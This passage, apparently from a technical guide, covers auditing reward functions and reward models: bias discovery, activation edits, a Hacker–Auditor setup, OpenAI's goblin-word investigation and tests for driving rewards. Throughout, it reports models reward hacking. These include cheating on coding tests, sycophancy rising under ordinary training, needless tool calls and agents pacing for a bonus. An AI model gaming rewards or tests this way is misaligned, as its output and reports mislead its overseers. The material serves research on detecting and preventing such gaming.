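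Someone has to think of each of these biases before testing for it, but a language model can help. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one propose biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing and responses with made-up content.

### RewardExplainer and its six behaviours

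*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe what a reward model prefers. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of what the higher-scoring response does more. To test each description, another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The paper then uses descriptions that passed and failed to train the explainer further, so that it can describe new pairs without any edits.

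In tests on three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainer's descriptions passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Since more than half of the descriptions failed, a reviewer should still run the edits on any description before relying on it.

One of their examples asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response showed steps, gave 24 as the answer and scored 4.8. The other gave v = 4, with 95% confidence, and scored 2.4. Adding steps to the second response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model evidently gives higher scores to responses with steps, even when the steps lead to a wrong answer. This preference might still help a language model learn, but only a training run could show whether it does.

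The edits sometimes change more than they should. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response wrongly said that cattle have wings. An edit meant to make the response answer directly before giving context added a first sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new sentence also made the correct answer much clearer, which any good reward model should score higher. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, though one of the two had written the edits.

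Single edits can also miss preferences that depend on a combination of features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models explicit measures of length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. They found that each measure had a weak effect alone but that their interactions mattered. A model might, for example, give long refusals high scores without scoring long answers highly in general.

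He and colleagues used 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to identify six behaviours that might invite reward hacking. They illustrate them with a question about a model that was 68% accurate before an update and is expected to be about 70% accurate after it, give or take 2 points between runs. The plain answer is to expect around 70%.

| Behaviour | How it changes the plain answer |
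|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing again in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Starts by repeating the earlier figure of 68% |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
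| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

The edits measured whether the reward model gave higher scores to a behaviour, but calling that behaviour a potential bias was a judgement, which He and colleagues made with help from a language model. The judgement is easy for padding and harder for the last row. The question mentions variation between runs, so a good answer might well include a range, but nothing in the question supports the 80–90% figure. A reviewer could compare the scores of answers with correct and invented ranges. If the reward model scores both the same, it needs training to distinguish them, because removing its preference for ranges altogether would also penalise the correct ones.

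He and colleagues then tried to train the six preferences away. They took pairs of responses that people had already judged, added one of the behaviours to each rejected response, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores before extra training, after ordinary data and after targeted data. The first two benchmarks test resistance to hacking and bias, and the third tests general judgement.

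| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain. The targeted data made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the first two models. The last column is the most relevant to whether the preferences serve a purpose. If padding or polish had been a useful sign of quality, training the reward model to discount it should have made its judgements worse, but the scores changed by less than two points in either direction. He and colleagues did not train a language model on the revised rewards, so the result doesn't show whether any of the six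 behaviours helps a learner.

### Switching off a signal inside the network

A reviewer can also leave the text alone and change how the network represents it. Fein and colleagues took the network's last internal activations, a list of numbers h from which it computes the score. They averaged h over responses with a feature, such as padding, and over matching responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then removed that direction from every response:

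$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1 the direction disappears completely, and a smaller α removes only part of it. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, the removal changes it by

$$-\alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,(p \cdot h)$$

Here p · h measures how strongly the feature is present in a response, and w · p measures how strongly the reward model rewards it. A reward model can therefore represent length clearly without rewarding it.

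Removing the length direction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score on new maths problems from 0.076 to 0.007, with little effect on accuracy. When Fein and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, it fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Evidently, little of the reward models' accuracy depended on length.

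The results for confidence were more complicated because they differed between reward models. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, it would prefer high confidence on questions where it could pick out the correct answer and low confidence on the others. In one reward model, built on Qwen, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred label and the model's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, built on Llama by the same developer with the same training method, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The preference for confidence was mostly a distortion in the first model but also reflected which answers were right in the second, so a finding about one reward model can't be assumed to hold for another.

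Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss. This makes sense, since users are often right, and a reward model that ignored their suggestions would lose useful evidence.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured five features in 500 examples: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell with it most consistently, and set those neurons to their median values. They edited fewer than 2% of all neurons, most of them in the early layers.

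The neuron edit barely changed the reward models' own accuracy. On pairs where the better response was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 85.1%. However, the penalty lowered its accuracy on pairs where the better response was longer, which the neuron edit did not do.

The edits seemed to matter more in training. Shinoda and colleagues used a small reward model to label data for a Llama model, with and without the edits. With the edits, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. Its answers did not get shorter, so brevity can't explain the gain. The same edits gave mixed results with a Gemma model, whose unadjusted win rate fell slightly. Results like these are more useful to a reviewer than benchmark accuracy because they show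 how the preferences affect a particular learner.

Both methods start from a list of suspected features, but *sparse autoencoders* don't need one. They are networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. A researcher can look for features that change the score when switched off. This could reveal a preference that nobody suspected, but the results so far are modest. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that it did not find all the features that affect reward. A commenter questioned whether the method beats looking at what the model likes and working out which false cues it relies on. The author replied that the features could help with that by showing what makes one response different from another.

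### Training an auditor to recognise exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with a language model, the *Hacker*, which learns to write responses that score highly under a fixed reward model. A second network, the *Auditor*, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker also loses reward when the Auditor flags its response, so the two improve together.

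The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its good examples are responses that people preferred, checked against a measure of the task. For bad examples, it can't use everything the Hacker writes, because some high-scoring responses deserve their scores. Beigi and colleagues rank the Hacker's responses by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the one people preferred, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares two directions in the network's activations, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's, and is 1 when they match. A response is therefore suspicious if it outscores the preferred one for what looks like a different reason.

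Once trained, the Auditor's estimate A reduces the reward for suspicious responses while a new language model learns:

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

In the experiments, γ = 2 or 3 worked best, depending on the task. The formula assumes positive rewards. If a reward model gives a bad response −3, multiplying by a small A raises the reward towards 0, so a reviewer should check the range of scores before using the formula.

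In a test with 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model gave the two groups averages of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The information needed to separate them was in the network but did not reach the score. Results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
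|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Solves held-out coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%.

The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and the type of error, and that its average AUC, the probability that it rates a random good response above a random exploit, was 0.82. Error rates that low would imply an AUC of at least 0.88 on the same responses, so the two figures presumably come from different test sets, and some exploits must be harder to catch than the error rates suggest. An Auditor trained on sycophancy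 recognised exploits based on length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of those and coding was not much better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

An Auditor comes closer than the other methods to judging purpose, since it is meant to separate deserved rewards from undeserved ones. But the preference data determines what counts as deserved. If labellers liked confident answers for bad reasons, the Auditor will probably treat confidence as real quality, unless the check against the task catches the mistake. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. A flag from the Auditor is a good reason to show the response to people who can check it carefully.

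### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The fullest public account of an audit in a commercial system is OpenAI's investigation of why its models mentioned goblins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users said that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and "goblin" by much more, but the increases didn't seem alarming and the company didn't investigate further for some months.

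The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they appeared. Two thirds of the goblins came from the Nerdy personality, which mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions told the model to be playful with language, which was part of the explanation. But the instructions alone didn't explain why the habit was growing from one model to the next.

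OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare training outputs with and without the creatures, and the comparison pointed to the reward for the Nerdy personality. That reward favoured the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited, but this figure doesn't measure how large the preference was. Responses with goblins in them were probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and scoring the response again would be a more controlled test, and would show how much of the preference was for the creatures themselves.

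OpenAI also had to explain why goblins were spreading to responses without the Nerdy personality, where the reward never applied. It found many goblins and gremlins in the examples that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, some of which earlier models had written. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after launch, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. A reviewer who removes a bad reward therefore also has to check the data that models produced while that reward was in use.

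OpenAI could quickly tell whether the preference was intended, because it knew what it had designed the reward to do. An outsider with only the reward model's weights would have found the preference but could not have known whether someone wanted it. There was also little reason to think the preference was useful. For one that might well help, such as the preference for written steps, the company would have needed to train models with and without it. OpenAI's fixes can't serve as that experiment because it changed several things. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and when it found goblins in GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. A later drop in goblins would therefore not show how much the reward had contributed.

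## Testing a suspect term by ranking, removal and retraining

To find out what one term does, a reviewer has to change that term alone and measure the result by the true objective. Training new policies to do this takes a lot of compute. The reviewer can first work out which behaviours the reward favours with and without the term, which takes only arithmetic and some judgement about which behaviour is better.

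### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers about self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning that it might have one.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour, with no guarantee or good argument that this is safe |
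| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours risks that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that raises their return |
| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward until their learner did well |
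| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping terms included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, for not steering straight and for having the turn signal on. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, eight clearly used shaping. None of those eight separated it from the true reward, so readers have to guess which terms are shaping.

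Redundant terms can also make later tests misleading. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers injuries, and the repair penalty also covers wear. If a reviewer deletes the repair penalty and the car drives just as carefully, the collision penalty may be the reason.

To check for a loophole, the reviewer takes a drive that shows the bad behaviour, makes a copy that differs only in that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the drive with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably encourages it.

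### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate the returns of both cars for nine of the ten papers. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

One of the seven was a reward for the driving simulator CARLA. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route collects about 501 points, and a parked car collects 0. The fault is in the relative weights of the two terms. Both measure something the designers care about, so a reviewer who looked only for terms that don't belong would miss it.

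The third check asks how much risk a reward accepts. The reviewer finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

A reward from 2018 for turning at an intersection gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. A parked car runs out the clock and gets −1, a successful turn gets 0.8, and a crash halfway gets −10.1. The two sides are equal when

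$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835$$

At that rate the car completes about five turns for every crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes once every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash about once per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the crash rate in Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

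The same equation can test the earlier argument that a beginner will stay parked unless the crash penalty is lenient. For the turning task, the largest penalty that still makes driving worthwhile is about 2.7 for a learner that crashes on half its drives, 17 for one that crashes on a tenth of them, and 179 for one that crashes on a hundredth. Holding the learner to even the drunk teenager's record, about one crash per 2,000 km, would require a penalty of about 180,000, and any beginner would then stay parked.

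Knox and colleagues propose phasing in the realistic penalty, but this has not been tested. Based on the calculation above, one way to do it would be to measure the current crash rate and keep the penalty just below the level at which the learner would stop driving. The argument can therefore justify a lenient penalty early in training, but not at the end.

### Comparing whole rankings

One pair of drives can expose a fault, but it gives no overall measure. The measure from Muslimani and colleagues that compares a person's ranking with the ranking by return does. Its name is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and its formula is

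$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A risky policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes therefore has an expected return of 4. Ranked by return, the order is success, risky policy, parked car, crash. A person would probably put the parked car above the risky policy. The rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A reviewer should read the list of disagreements even when the score is fairly high, because the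 one disagreement here means choosing a car that crashes on one drive in ten over one that stays parked.

The coefficient judges a whole reward. To judge one term, a reviewer can calculate it with the term and without it. In the three-cell corridor, the best behaviour from cell 1 is to walk straight to the goal, followed by a detour through cell 0, and the worst is to pace between cells 1 and 2 forever. The returns under several added terms are:

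| Added term | Straight to goal | Detour | Pacing | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| +0.2 per step right | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1 |
| +0.3 per step right | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.58 | −0.33 |
| +1 per step right | 2.80 | 3.17 | 5.26 | −1 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.10 | −0.27 | −1 | 1 |

If the sample did not include pacing, the bonus of 0.3 would also score 1, so the examples have to cover very different behaviours. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the task with the hungry and thirsty animal, coefficients from 12 examples closely matched those from 1,200.

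Another good source of examples is a policy trained on the suspect reward, since it will have learned some of the behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people to compare such a policy with a safe reference policy, then learn a correction to add to the reward. Their method discourages changes where the reward already matches people's preferences, and where it doesn't, it tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour. A reviewer could check where the correction is large. If it is large mostly on steps where one term adds to the reward, that term is probably misspecified.

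Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps designers. In the 2025 study described earlier, practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it could not contain the mistakes a real expert might make.

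In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match one expert's preferences. Everyone could see the returns for each pair of landings, but only six people saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard error in each group was nearly 20 percentage points. The coefficient didn't save much work, since people who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

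The researchers also had a program fit the weights to a smooth version of the coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two landings, y is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and a larger α makes the formula depend less on the size of the difference. These weights gave a 70% success rate, while the task's default reward gave 100%, so fitting a sample of rankings doesn't guarantee good training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that a reward model can have a low error on its test data and still train a bad policy, mainly because training moves the policy away from the behaviour in that data.

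### Removing the term

In a removal test, the auditor trains some policies with the term and others without it, then scores both groups by the true objective. Comparing their training rewards would be misleading, because removing a bonus lowers the total even if behaviour stays the same.

Removing shaping can lower or raise the success rate, even within one family of tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports ten runs per condition on small grid worlds, with hand-written shaping and with only the sparse reward for success. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate was 100% with shaping and 2.3% without it. In a task with four rooms, it was 17.7% with shaping and 27.2% without. In a third task, with a gap in a strip of lava, the two rates were almost equal.

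The paper also shows, by accident, how much chance can affect such tests. Its main method has a language model revise a reward after reading automatic warnings about a short training run. The researchers removed the warning rules one at a time and ran the method three times for each removal. On one task, the success rate fell from 71% to 18% without the rule that detects stalled learning. But that rule applies only after 1,000 attempts, and the short runs lasted 500, so it could never have produced a warning, and the entire 53-point drop was noise. A reviewer who removed a reward term and saw the same drop over three runs would probably have called the term essential.

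Small test sets add more noise. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way when measured on 36 questions, and 4.4 points when measured on 500. The margin for the difference between two models is wider, about 6 points if each answers a different set of 500 questions. Using the same questions for both usually narrows it.

Both groups also need the same amount of training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent with the default reward scored 453 after 1,000 attempts and 882 after 1,600. With the revised rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the score after 1,600 attempts was 525. The default reward did much better with equal training, and the revision looks like an improvement only when compared with the shorter default run.

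Removing several terms at once takes fewer training runs, but the results are harder to interpret. Verma's reward for a search agent had one term for correct answers and four for behaviour. One of the four rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the others penalised excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. When Verma removed all four, the agent made the needless tool calls mentioned earlier, and training then collapsed. Simply adding all four to the reward for correctness led to the exploit, and average accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

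Neither result shows which terms helped and which did harm. Verma started removing the terms individually, but one run ran out of memory, another stopped early and a third never began. The version that worked best gated all four terms on correctness, an option a reviewer would have missed by considering only whether to keep or delete them.

### Fading the term and changing the learner

Removing a term from the start tests both whether the learner needs the term to learn and whether the finished policy needs it to keep behaving well. Fading tests the second by training with the term, gradually lowering its weight to zero, and then continuing to train on the rest of the reward.

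If leaving the term out from the start hurts performance but fading it out later does not, the term is guidance and the designer can phase it out. If fading also hurts performance, the term either expresses part of the goal or makes up for a lasting weakness in the learner, as the simulated bird's bonus for neglected actions did. There is little evidence on fading, and the closest example so far is the language models that learned hard problems from a dense reward and then trained on success alone.

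Changing the learner tests whether a term helps only in the setup where it was found, which earlier results on overfitted rewards suggest is a real risk. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) evaluated each reward by training 540 agents, one for every combination of three algorithms, six learning rates, three exploration settings and ten random seeds. Training that many was feasible because the environment was a four-by-four grid.

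A reviewer who can make only one change should probably try a stronger learner or a longer run, because either may reveal an exploit that the original learner did not find. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which larger networks sometimes got a higher training reward while doing worse on the true objective. Gao and colleagues' process reward looked acceptable after two passes through the data but had failed badly after five.

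### Training a new policy on a frozen reward model

A reward model and a policy are often trained together. The policy produces behaviour, people compare examples of it, and their comparisons are used to update the reward model. The resulting policy may behave well even if the final reward model could not have been used to train it from scratch. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend a *relearning* test, in which they freeze the reward model, train a new policy from random weights and score it by the true objective.

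They tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with artificial preferences based on the known reward. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they trained ten reward models, and five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

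Their explanation is that a well-trained policy mostly runs well, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from running badly to running well. A new policy starts out running badly and gets poor feedback at that stage. The effect did not appear in their small grid worlds, so the explanation may not apply everywhere.

In another experiment, the agent's task was to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little training data from the outer room and sometimes mistakenly gave very high scores there. Many new policies pursued those scores and got almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, each new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policy's performance hardly changed, so testing it alone would have missed both the scoring errors and the benefit of averaging.

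A policy can fail the relearning test because the reward model rewards the wrong behaviour or because the model is hard to learn from. Scoring the new and original policies with the frozen reward model can help distinguish the two. If the new policy scores higher, it has found behaviour that the model rewards too highly. If it scores lower, it has failed to learn what the model rewards, so the problem may only be that the model is hard to learn from. Neither result identifies a particular preference. To do that, the reviewer has to reduce the suspected preference in the reward model and repeat the test.

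### Keeping the components separate

Most of these tests are easier to interpret if the training code records each reward component separately. Verma logs the components for every attempt, along with accuracy, the searches made and whether the retrieved text supports the answer. If the total reward rises while accuracy falls, the logs show which component is growing.

In GRPO, only reward differences within a group of responses matter, so a component's average size can be misleading. The log should therefore include how much each component varies within a group.

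The learner can also keep a separate value estimate for each component. For any fixed policy, the expected return is the sum of the expected returns from the components, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k^\pi(s,a)$$

where Q_k is the expected return from component k alone. The reviewer can then see which component accounts for a particular choice. Take the learner that paces in the corridor because of the bonus of 1 for each step right. In cell 2, turning back is worth 4.74, all from the bonus. Leaving is worth 2, half from the bonus and half from the goal. The bonus favours turning back by 3.74, the goal favours leaving by 1, and the bonus wins. The estimates must all refer to the policy that the learner actually follows. If each component's estimate assumed the actions that are best for that component alone, they would not add up.

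*When LLM Reward Design Fails* automates a simple version of this comparison. Its program warns of possible reward hacking when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The rule suits cases like one in which the agent received 0.02 for every step forward, walked in circles, and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

The same rule failed on simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success. The success rate was always 0 while the reward was around 2,000, so the warning appeared every time and the language model kept removing useful shaping terms. A mismatch between reward and success is a reason to investigate, but only if the measure of success works.

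It is also unclear how much the warnings contribute. On the larger key-and-door task, rewards revised with the full feedback reached 97.6% success, compared with 87.6% for those revised with a fixed list of common faults plus the training numbers, and 68.6% for those revised with the numbers alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from knowing the common faults in advance.

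### One term from start to finish

The walking robots' foot air-time term can show how these tests work together. It scores each step as its time in the air minus 0.4 seconds.

The loop test comes first because it takes no effort, and it has already shown that the term isn't potential-based. Ranking comes next. Suppose a two-legged robot always has one foot in the air. In ten seconds, swings of 0.5 seconds give 20 touchdowns and a total of +2, while swings of 0.3 seconds give about 33 touchdowns and a total of −3.3. The reviewer can compare this gap of 5.3 with the reward the robot loses by missing its commanded speed, to see how far it could miss that speed and still earn more overall by taking slower steps.

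A better pair to rank is a robot marching on the spot and a robot standing still, both with a commanded speed of zero. The term gives marching +2 and standing 0, so the reward favours marching unless the code switches the term off at zero speed or other penalties outweigh it. If the reward does favour marching, the reviewer has found a fault without training a policy, and could fix it without deleting the term.

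An auditor can then check the logs from existing training runs to see whether the term still varies much late in training. The next step is to fade the term out while continuing to train an already trained policy, which takes less compute than training again from the start. A full removal test with several seeds follows, and the last step is to change the learner.

Some of these results already exist for the humanoid that hopped until its designers either added an air-time term to the reward or tuned the exploration noise. The humanoid needed the term with one exploration setting but not with another, so air time probably shouldn't be a permanent part of the goal.

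Fading out the air-time bonus could show whether it is still needed. If the robot keeps walking without it, the designers can leave it out of the final stage of training. If the robot goes back to hopping, the commands alone don't specify what the designers want, and they should add a direct measure of walking to the true objective. The air-time bonus would be an odd choice for that measure, since a hopping robot can also keep its feet in the air for longer than 0.4 seconds.

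The table gives the likely verdict for each result, for hand-written terms and learned preferences alike.

| Result | Likely verdict | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One potential function explains the term, with the right discount and endings | Policy-invariant shaping | Whether it speeds up or slows down this learner |
| With the term, clearly worse behaviour has a higher return | Misspecified at its current weight | Whether a learner will find that behaviour |
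| The term leaves a varied ranking unchanged | No fault found | What happens with behaviours or environments outside the sample |
| Removing it from the start lowers true performance | Useful in this learning context | Whether it is guidance or part of the goal |
| Removing it from the start changes nothing | Unnecessary in this learning context | Whether another learner needs it, or whether it protects something nobody measured |
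| Performance holds after it fades | Guidance that can be temporary | Whether a stronger learner would later drift away |
| Performance falls after it fades | Part of the goal, or lasting help for a limited learner | Which of the two |
| Its contribution rises as true performance falls, and removing it prevents the fall | Exploited term | Whether gating or rewriting it would work better than deletion |
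| A new policy fails on the frozen reward model | The reward model cannot teach the task alone | Which preference is responsible |

The fifth row is the most dangerous to act on, as the torque penalty example showed. Before deleting a term on this evidence, the reviewer should consider what the term might protect and check that the true objective measures that.

### When full retraining costs too much

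Developers can't retrain a large language model to test every doubtful preference in its reward. They can instead sample many responses, pick the highest-scoring ones with and without that preference in the reward, and have people judge them. This is quick, but it only selects among responses the model already writes, so it can miss exploits that a model would learn through training.

Auditors can also run the removal test on a smaller model. Finding that the preference is harmful there is a good reason to act, but finding no harm is weaker evidence, because a larger model may find exploits that the small one can't. Gradually reducing the preference's weight from a late checkpoint of the large model avoids the change in scale, but it can't show whether the preference was useful earlier in training.

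A habit can also remain after the term that taught it has gone. If no other term penalises the habit, further training has little reason to remove it. The KL penalty can even hold it in place. For two responses with equal scores, the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

In the earlier example, a preference worth 0.1 made the model write the goblin answer 73% of the time. If the developers delete that preference but use the trained model as the new reference policy, the best policy still writes the goblin answer 73% of the time. To undo this, they have to return to the old reference policy or add an opposite preference of the same size.

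If a removal test starts from a model already trained with the term, the term can look harmless because removing it changes nothing. The comparison should start from weights saved before the term was added and use data that no affected model generated, since OpenAI's creature words also spread through training examples.

### Writing down what each term is for

Much of this testing replaces information that the designers once had. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten driving papers and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time steps. They had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. All eight groups that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error, so they presumably had a reason for each change at the time.

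Knox and colleagues consider two kinds of trial and error legitimate. Designers may tune a separately defined shaping term, since that is part of the learning method, and they may change the true reward when they realize from a trained policy's behavior that they had misunderstood what they wanted. Someone who sees only the final code can't distinguish these changes from tuning that only suited one learning algorithm.

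A useful record would state whether each term is meant as goal or guidance, which behaviour prompted it, which learner and settings it helped, and how much it improved the true objective. It should also say when to remove the term. For the air-time term, an entry might read: "This term is guidance. We added it because the robot hopped with the original exploration noise. It is off at zero speed. It should fade out once the robot walks reliably, and we should test it again if the learner changes." For a reward model, the equivalent record includes the labelling instructions, the source of the responses and any preferences the developers tried to add or remove.
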